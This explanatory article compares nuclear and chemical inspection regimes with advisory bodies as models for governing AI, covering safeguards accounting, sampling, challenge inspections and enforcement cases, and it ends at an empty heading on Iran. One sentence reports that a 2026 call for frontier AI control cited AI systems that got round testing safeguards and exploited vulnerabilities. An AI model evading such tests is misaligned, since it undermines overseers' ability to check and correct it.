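# Inspection bodies and guidance bodies as models for the international governance of AI

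## What is the difference between a body that inspects and a body that advises?

International organisations that deal with cross-border hazards differ in what they may do inside a member state. An inspection body has a treaty right to check sites, records or materials there. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A guidance body issues standards, advice or assessments, and has no right to inspect without the state's fresh consent. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, are both guidance bodies. Since 2023, companies, researchers and the United Nations (UN) have proposed both kinds as models for governing artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes in the same sentence,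 although they place very different demands on member countries.

### The basic terms

A treaty obligation is a promise that a state has made to other states in a binding agreement. A state that breaks it violates international law, even if nobody punishes the breach. A standard describes how to do something, or how much of something is acceptable, such as the amount of pesticide residue in grain. Many standards are voluntary, but a treaty can oblige states to apply them. Compliance means acting as the obligation or standard requires.

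Inspection means that outsiders visit a plant, read its records and take samples. Verification is the wider job of gathering and weighing evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. Inspectors supply some of that evidence, and the rest may come from satellite images, trade data or the state's own declaration of what it holds. Enforcement is the separate step of penalizing a party that has broken its commitment, and inspectors often have no power to take it. In November 2026, for example, the IAEA had been without access to key Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025, and the agency urged Iran in its latest report to let inspectors back by "incremental steps" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

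Sovereignty is a state's authority to run its own affairs on its own territory without anyone's permission. A state gives up a little of it with every agreement it joins, by ceding some control over its decisions, territory or secrets. Fear of losing that control is a large part of why states resist inspectors.

### Two scales

Inspecting and advising are the ends of a range that takes two scales to describe properly, one for how binding the rules are and one for how far outsiders may check compliance. Bodies often rank high on one scale and low on the other. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members to a complete ban but has no inspectors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites it as a case where negotiations over verification failed. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets measures against money laundering, issues recommendations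 that are not legally binding, yet assessors from other countries examine a member's laws and its record of applying them.

Ho and colleagues describe self-reporting as the least intrusive form of checking, with the Paris Agreement on climate as their example. Bodies such as FATF and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) go further and monitor whether a state has adopted the right regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. These bodies mostly check the regulator. An ICAO auditor, for example, examines a country's aviation authority and leaves it to that authority to examine the airlines. In the most intrusive form, international inspectors visit the facility itself, as under IAEA safeguards, which check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Ho and colleagues add that it is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

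International bodies differ in how strongly they bind governments. The IPCC, at the weakest end, issues findings and does not tell governments what to do. Its mantra, which Maas and Villalobos (2023) quote in *International AI Institutions*, is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Codex standards go further because they do prescribe, but nobody can enforce them directly. ICAO's standards rest on a treaty, but it lets a state give notice that its own practice differs. A treaty ban such as the one on chemical weapons does not give states that option.

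| Body | Purpose | How binding is the rule? | How far may outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safeguards | Checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons | Binding under each state's safeguards agreement | Inspectors visit sites, take samples and install cameras |
| IAEA, reactor safety | Helps states run nuclear plants safely | Mostly voluntary standards | Expert missions, by invitation |
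| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Oversees the treaty ban on chemical weapons | Binding | Inspectors visit declared sites; a member can also request an inspection of another member's suspect site |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets common rules for international flight | Treaty standards, but a state may give notice of differences | Auditors examine the national aviation authority |
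| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Sets measures against money laundering and terrorist financing | Not legally binding, with strong outside pressure | Assessors from other countries review laws and practice |
| Codex Alimentarius Commission | Writes food safety and labelling standards | Voluntary | No checking |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses climate science for governments | No rules, only findings | No checking |

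The IAEA needs two rows because it both inspects and advises. Its safeguards staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). On reactor safety, the agency mainly advises. It publishes safety standards and sends review teams to countries that ask for them, while national regulators license the reactors and decide whether one must shut down. The arrangement for reactors is softer, even though an accident can spread radiation over several countries, because states have been far more willing to let foreigners count their uranium than run their power stations.

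This double role has caused some confusion in the AI debate, since a person who asks for "an IAEA for AI" could want a body that inspects or one that advises. Maas and Villalobos report Stewart's argument that AI systems cannot be safeguarded in the way nuclear material can, and that the better precedent is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, a set of IAEA advisory missions. In these missions the agency acts as an independent third party and assesses how well prepared a country's regulators are.

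### How the comparison reached AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Most of the compute for frontier models is in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips that use a great deal of electricity. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or will help a user make a weapon. People who favour inspection are interested in data centres because they are physical and hard to hide. Evaluations interest supporters of both kinds of body, since a guidance body could standardise the tests and an inspection body could insist on running them.

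In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. By superintelligence they meant future systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. They wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for such work. For any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely the developer deployed its model. They thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. Companies would begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and national governments would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

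OpenAI's proposal used the IAEA's name, but the body it described would have considerably more power. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it has no general power to limit how many reactors a country builds or how it uses them. The proposed body could also restrict deployment, as a licensing authority can.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took up a milder version of the idea three weeks later. At the press briefing *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* (2023), he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and that only member states could create one. Asked what attracted him to the model, he first called the IAEA a "very solid, knowledge-based institution", and then said it had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by "such models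 as" the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He also gave reasons why AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could cross borders leaving very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

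Each of the three names implies a different institution. A body on IPCC lines would only establish what is known about AI risk. This idea is older than OpenAI's. Maas and Villalobos trace it to 2018, when France and Canada first planned an "Intergovernmental Panel on AI", which became the Global Partnership on AI. They also report the main objection to it, from Roberts, who points out that nearly two decades of multilateral scientific assessments came before the IPCC, and that AI has no such foundation. A body on ICAO lines would set standards for national regulators and certify countries that met them. Its attraction is that countries would have an incentive to comply. Ho and colleagues observe that states keep out flights from countries without ICAO certification and could restrict imports of AI in the same way. Maas and Villalobos also describe a version by Trager and others in which each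 state keeps its own domestic regulator, partly to keep company secrets from international inspectors.

The nuclear comparison also predates OpenAI's use of it. By 2021 Chesterman had proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA, and there were earlier proposals for a global watchdog. OpenAI and Guterres brought the idea from academic journals into diplomacy, and it is still discussed in both. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison is appealing because both technologies have civilian and military uses, could harm whole societies, and have set off races between great powers. Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they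 weaken the analogy less than critics suppose, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that plainly would not work for AI. That argument seems to justify studying the IAEA, but it gives less support for copying it.

### The range of models

Maas and Villalobos give the fullest map of the alternatives. They sort 49 proposals for new AI institutions, along with 35 commonly cited precedents, into seven models according to what the institution is for:

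- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilising relations and responding to emergencies
- joint research
- distributing benefits and access

Inspection belongs mainly to the fourth category, enforcement, where proposals were found to be "particularly widespread". Codex appears under norm-setting, and ICAO and FATF under coordination. The IAEA appears in four of the seven categories. It is an example of both a regulator and an enforcer, its 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a model for emergencies, and its nuclear fuel bank is a model for sharing benefits.

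The review surveys ideas and leaves open how well the models work. The favourite precedent, the IAEA, developed its powers over forty years, which is a long time compared with the pace of AI. The review records that the agency was founded in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading part in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997.

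By early 2024, the search for a single model had lost momentum. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) judged that the problems were too many-sided, the actors too varied and the geopolitics too difficult for any single body. They expected a "regime complex", a loose collection of overlapping institutions with no one in charge. Climate policy already works this way, with the IPCC supplying the science and separate treaties and funds handling the rest. They acknowledge that such an arrangement leaves gaps between institutions and lets states choose the forum that suits them.

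### Why governments returned to the question in 2026

The idea of a single institution came back in the autumn of 2026, this time from heads of government. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, pointed to capable AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it at the start, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By mid-October more than 30 countries had backed it, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. The call asks for mandatory testing before release and proposes exploring an international institution that could both set standards and enable verification. Komaitis supports the testing but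 doubts the institution. He would rather build expertise in many places and connect it, as the internet's technical bodies did.

Nine governments and nine companies also argued, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), that no country could manage the risks alone because the models and their effects cross borders. But the declaration leaves oversight with national authorities, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year, and warned that humanity would need international oversight to keep control of the technology (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, Euronews, 2026).

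## How does an inspection regime check what a state declares?

Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check the declaration against plant records, their own measurements and information from other sources. As in a financial audit, it is easier to confirm that the declaration is accurate about the material it lists than to show that the state has no undeclared material.

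### The agreement and the declaration

Inspectors get their rights from a safeguards agreement between the agency and the state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In 2024, 182 of the 190 states under safeguards had one, according to the IAEA. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each offer a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to safeguard. It applied safeguards at only ten facilities across the five countries in 2023, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024). The system therefore applies mainly to countries that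 have agreed not to have nuclear weapons.

Once a comprehensive agreement takes effect, the state sends an initial report listing its nuclear material, then reports every change. Full accounting begins when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Before that stage, the state mainly reports imports and exports. It also submits the design of each facility, so that inspectors know how material moves through the plant and where to place their instruments. Under the current rule, it must submit the design as soon as it decides to build. Iran was not applying that rule in 2023, although the agency considers it a legal obligation.

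Plant operators keep the original records, and a national authority collects them and reports to the IAEA, so the quality of the reports depends heavily on that authority. The IAEA has found that some states still have not set up the national accounting system their agreements require, and that some authorities lack legal powers, resources or independence from the plants they supervise. The agency offers them training.

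Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures. The original version, from 1974, suspended even the initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out checks, so the agency could not confirm that the quantities were small. In 2005 the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, recognised this as a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state had to agree to the change. Twenty-one states still had the old version at the end of 2023, and 15 a year later, after Saudi Arabia and five others amended or gave up theirs. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep the old version.

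### Balancing the books

The agency divides a state's nuclear sites into material balance areas, where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. About once a year the operator takes stock of what is physically there, and inspectors check the result. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant began the year with 500 kg, received 300 kg, shipped 280 kg and ended with 517 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. The figure should be zero in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, because inspectors count the assemblies. It is almost never zero in a plant that handles powders or liquids, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement contains some error. Inspectors have to judge whether a gap is larger than those errors can explain.

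Inspectors also need to know how large a gap would be dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures this in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency also sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material, which is the longest time a diversion should go undetected.

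| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | One year |

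The time limits reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Separated plutonium might take days or weeks. Spent fuel needs chemical processing first, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. The two goals also guard against different methods of theft. The quantity goal covers a state that takes small amounts over a whole year. Inspectors also return during the year in case a state seizes a large amount at once and races to build a weapon. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says the agency put more emphasis on the quantity goal in its overall evaluations (FDD 2017).

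The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that inspectors had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost a year. Iran had enriched it to about 60%, so 42 kg of it contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. The 440 kg therefore comes to between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one within a month.

The figures are debatable conventions. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, while the table's 8 kg includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. The largest plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kg of it a year. If operators can measure the balance to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not show that one bomb's worth had gone missing from such a plant, so the agency also has to watch the material.

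### Visits, seals and cameras

For routine inspections, the standard agreement requires 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere. The IAEA may also make some visits unannounced. A state can reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced ones, and the IAEA said this had seriously affected its work at the country's enrichment plants.

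At the site, inspectors compare the operator's books with the reports the state has sent to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They count items, weigh some of them, and use detectors that can identify nuclear material by its radiation while the container stays closed. They also take samples for laboratories to analyse. In a separate check, described in a safeguards tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, inspectors walk through the plant and compare it with the design information. A difference, such as a pipe that is not in the drawings, could mean the operator has misused the facility.

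Inspectors cannot stay at every site, so they leave equipment behind. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera over a spent-fuel pond records anything that moves. As long as the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors do not have to measure the same material again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Xinhua reported that the agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras. According to the IAEA, 165 facilities sent it data remotely in 2023.

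This equipment works only while the state allows it. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other devices the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran was making. The following year Iran let inspectors put cameras back in workshops at Esfahan but did not let them see the recordings. Inspectors who return after such a gap have to reconstruct what happened from the state's own records.

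### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely measure everything. Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty ten of them. Inspectors need a sample large enough that it would probably include at least one of those ten. A standard approximation gives its size:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and d is the smallest number of missing items that would matter.

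If inspectors choose n cans at random from N, the chance that they miss any particular empty can is 1 − n/N, and the chance that they miss all d empty cans is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. With N = 200, β = 0.1 and d = 10, the tenth root of 0.1 is 0.7943, so n ≈ 200 × 0.2057 = 41.1, and inspectors check 42 cans. An exact calculation, which accounts for inspectors never drawing the same can twice, gives 41, so the approximation is slightly cautious.

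If each can instead holds 8 kg, one missing can is enough for a weapon, so d falls to 1 and inspectors have to check 180 of the 200.

Changing the threshold affects the sample size, just as changing the size of the cans does. If governments decided that 4 kg of plutonium was dangerous, a thief would need only five of the original 0.8 kg cans, and the sample would rise from 42 to 74. At a threshold of 0.8 kg, it would rise to 180. Cutting the accepted risk from 10% to 5%, by comparison, adds only ten cans to the original sample. The inspectors' workload therefore depends heavily on a prior agreement about how much is dangerous. Without one, d has no value and the formula cannot be used. AI has no agreed counterpart to the 8 kg threshold for plutonium.

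A careful thief might take a tenth of the contents from each of 100 cans rather than empty any. Inspectors would then need to sample only five cans, because half the store has been tampered with, but they would have to measure each one precisely enough to notice that 10% was gone. The agency therefore plans for items that are missing, partly empty or only slightly short, and it uses slower, more accurate instruments on smaller samples as the expected shortfall in each item gets smaller.

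### Correct declarations and complete ones

The checks described so far test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is where the state says it is. A declaration is complete only if the state has left nothing off the list. Sampling cannot test completeness, because inspectors can only sample stores they know about.

The IAEA, for example, considers it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour, Syria, in 2007 was a reactor that Syria should have declared. Yet for 2023 it concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. Both statements can be true because the second covers only what Syria had declared. The IAEA reached the same conclusion about Iran that year, while questions about undeclared sites remained open.

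A comprehensive agreement gives the agency legal authority to check that a state's declaration is complete, but few tools for doing so. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that a state can add to its existing one. The Board approved the model text in 1997. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) treats the two agreements together as the current standard for verification, but states are not obliged to accept the protocol.

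Under the protocol, a state has to declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. A secret programme needs many of these things, so a state that wants to hide the programme has to make more false statements and keep them consistent.

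Inspectors also gain what the agency calls complementary access. They can go to any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared activity, and to other locations if they need to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already at the site. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial or military secrets.

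Environmental sampling makes these short visits more useful. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes shows whether anyone has enriched the uranium and how far. The particles are tiny and spread easily, so a state may find it difficult to remove them all from a building. In Iran, inspectors used complementary access to visit a location that the government had not declared, and the agency found particles of processed uranium there. The particles showed that material had been present, and the agency then spent years asking where it had come from.

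The agency also works from Vienna to identify sites worth visiting. Its analysts read scientific papers, trade data and news reports, examine information from other governments, and buy satellite images. They acquired more than 2,800 images in 2025, according to Xinhua, up from 1,768 in 2023.

Inspectors can use remote evidence such as satellite imagery to decide where to look, but they usually have to visit a site to confirm what is happening there. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. In late 2023, analysts saw a strong flow of water from the cooling system of a new reactor at Yongbyon, and in December there were signs that the water was warm, which was consistent with the reactor having started up. The IAEA said it could not confirm whether the reactor was operating without access to the site.

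### The yearly conclusion

Each year the agency combines this evidence and publishes a conclusion for each state. To reach the most favourable one, the broader conclusion, it must find no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, or undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. Only states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol can qualify. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 were as follows.

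| Type of arrangement | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
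| Original small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| Agreement for particular facilities or items | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material at the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |

So the agency vouched for all nuclear activity in fewer than half of the states it inspected. For 2025, 75 states again received the broader conclusion and another 63 were still under evaluation, according to the European Union. A state can also miss the broader conclusion through no fault of its own, as Ukraine did for 2025 because the war kept inspectors away from some of the material it had declared. In Iran, the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at several facilities.

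The agency can visit declared sites less often in states that earn the broader conclusion, because it is more confident that they have no hidden plant to process stolen material. Seventy states had this arrangement for at least part of 2023. More generally, the agency now plans its work country by country. Its analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, then decide which points on those routes to watch. Some governments, including Russia's, objected that this could lead to unequal treatment or too much reliance on foreign intelligence. The IAEA (2014) gave its Board a paper clarifying the method and promised to keep talking to states about it. Uniform rules are easier to defend as fair, but under them the agency would send many inspectors to count fuel in countries that give little cause for concern.

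The whole system is fairly small, by the IAEA's own figures. In 2023 the safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million from other contributions. It was responsible for 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material, so it had about €800 a year for each potential bomb. A core of just over 275 inspectors spends more than 14,000 days a year in the field. In 2024 the agency carried out over 3,150 verification activities at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, slightly more than in 2025.

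The IAEA's workload is growing faster than its budget. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, reported that budgets had stayed flat while inflation reduced their value. The Director General's chief of cabinet complained to reporters that inspectors now had to fly ten hours in economy class and then inspect a nuclear facility.

### Routine inspections of chemical plants

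The OPCW has a harder counting problem, because companies at thousands of sites make and use chemicals that could also go into weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that plastics manufacturers now use in bulk. The convention also covers other plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals, since a government might convert them to make weapons.

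A company reports its production to a national authority, which sends a declaration to the OPCW in The Hague. As with nuclear material, the duties depend on agreed amounts. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, the state must declare a plant that handles more than 1 tonne a year, and inspectors may visit if it handles more than 10 tonnes. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes of production.

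Inspectors give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for up to 96 hours. For Schedule 3 and the other organic chemical plants, they give 120 hours' notice and stay for no more than 24. The visit begins with a briefing from the company. Inspectors then tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration to check that it does what its owner says, and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. They may take samples. Unlike the IAEA, they do not keep a running balance of every kilogram, which would be unworkable for substances that factories consume by the tonne.

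The convention also limits the burden on each country. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants together, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such sites would therefore get at most eight inspections a year. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, out of nearly 5,000 sites open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, though they visit more sensitive plants more often. This system may discourage a company from cheating at a declared plant, but it gives little protection against a plant the state has never declared.

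### Challenge inspections

The convention addresses that second danger through challenge inspections. Any member may request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, to settle a question about possible non-compliance. The other member has no right to refuse. The requesting state sends its evidence to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states.

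The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. This default is unusual in international organisations, where a government can often block action by withholding its agreement.

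The Director-General must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, so that it cannot secretly remove evidence. It may dispute the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site and negotiate another, but it must give inspectors access inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect the site under managed access, unless the state agrees to an extension.

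No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and 2025. Governments have several reasons to hold back. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and perhaps how it found out. It also risks a request to inspect its own sites in return. A guilty state might use the 108 hours (four and a half days) to clean up well enough that inspectors find nothing, and the accuser would then have helped to clear it. The convention also lets a member take the quieter step of asking the Council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to reply.

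The procedure may deter cheating merely by existing, but that effect weakens when nobody has used it in nearly three decades. Its legal terms are about as strong as any government has accepted, but it depends on another government making an accusation. Complementary access under the Additional Protocol requires no accusation. IAEA staff decide when to request it, and they do so every year as part of their routine work.

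## What happens when an inspected state refuses or cheats?

When inspectors find a breach, or a state shuts them out, they report it, and other governments decide whether to punish the state. At the IAEA, the case goes first to the Board of Governors and then to the UN Security Council, and governments can stop it at either stage.

### From the inspector's report to the penalty

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the breach and must report the finding to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It can also cut technical aid and suspend the state's membership privileges.

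Non-compliance has no precise definition. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that the term appears in neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements, so the IAEA's Board judges each case on its own facts. This gives the Board flexibility, but outsiders often misread a finding of non-compliance as proof of a secret bomb programme. Under the standard agreement, the Board can act without such proof if the agency is unable to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material.

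| Step | Who decides | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a suspected breach | Inspectors and the Director General | Too little access or evidence |
| Finding of non-compliance | The Board, by a majority of votes cast | Too few votes (no state has a veto) |
| Report to the Security Council | The Board, by a majority of votes cast | Members can put off the vote |
| Binding demands, sanctions or approval of force | The Security Council, with at least nine of 15 votes | A veto by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States |
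| Applying the sanctions | Each government, under its own laws | Weak enforcement or open refusal |

The veto is the strongest of these barriers. If any of the five permanent members votes against a resolution, it fails automatically, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. Governments can still impose their own sanctions outside the Council, and some have used force, although its legality is doubtful without the Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

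The OPCW escalates cases in a similar way. Its Executive Council normally needs a two-thirds majority to make a decision. The conference of all OPCW members can suspend a state's rights, recommend sanctions or take a serious case to the Security Council, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Through the 1980s inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Iraqi engineers were meanwhile enriching uranium and designing a bomb, some of them in other buildings of the same complex, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its government also started a crash program to make a weapon from the inspected reactors' highly enriched fuel before the inspectors noticed, but the war that began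 in January 1991 stopped it.

In April 1991 the Security Council set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq's first declaration left out its enrichment work. A defector and satellite images pointed inspectors to the equipment, and in June a team photographed lorries rushing it away from a military site near Falluja while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and the Board found it in non-compliance the same month. In September inspectors seized papers on bomb design, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

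Over the next few years, inspectors removed Iraq's weapons-grade material and destroyed the equipment. They had exceptional support, since Iraq had just lost a war, was under sweeping sanctions and faced a Security Council that largely agreed. That agreement faded, and the inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Council it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and their own searches later confirmed the IAEA's finding.

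### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check this. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so they could use the ratio of the two to date the separation. The samples gave several dates, which contradicted the declaration. American satellite photographs also showed two buildings that looked like hidden stores for nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made.

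In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see both buildings in a special inspection, which the standard agreement allows when routine visits do not give the agency enough information. North Korea refused, calling the buildings military sites, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, which could have vetoed a tougher text, abstained.

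The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994, after another crisis, the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its exit from the treaty in January 2003. The Board again reported the case to the Council, which imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006.

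Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months. North Korea could still leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

### Syria, 2013

In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange an alternative under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its stockpile. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Although the country was in a civil war, an international mission had shipped the last of them out by June 2014.

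Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. OPCW inspectors found traces of chemicals that Syria had not listed, and Syria repeatedly amended the declaration without resolving the gaps. Chemical attacks also continued. The OPCW's fact-finding teams could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but they had no mandate to say who. A joint panel of the UN and the OPCW did, and in 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the panel's renewal.

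In 2018 OPCW members got round the veto by voting, over Russia's objections, to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible. Its investigators named the Syrian air force in 2020, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting and other rights. Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that the case remained largely unresolved, because Syria still did not comply, Russia protected it in the Security Council and the OPCW could impose few penalties of its own. Syria's position changed after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, and in 2025 the new government invited OPCW teams to visit the undeclared sites.

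### Iran, 2002 to 2026

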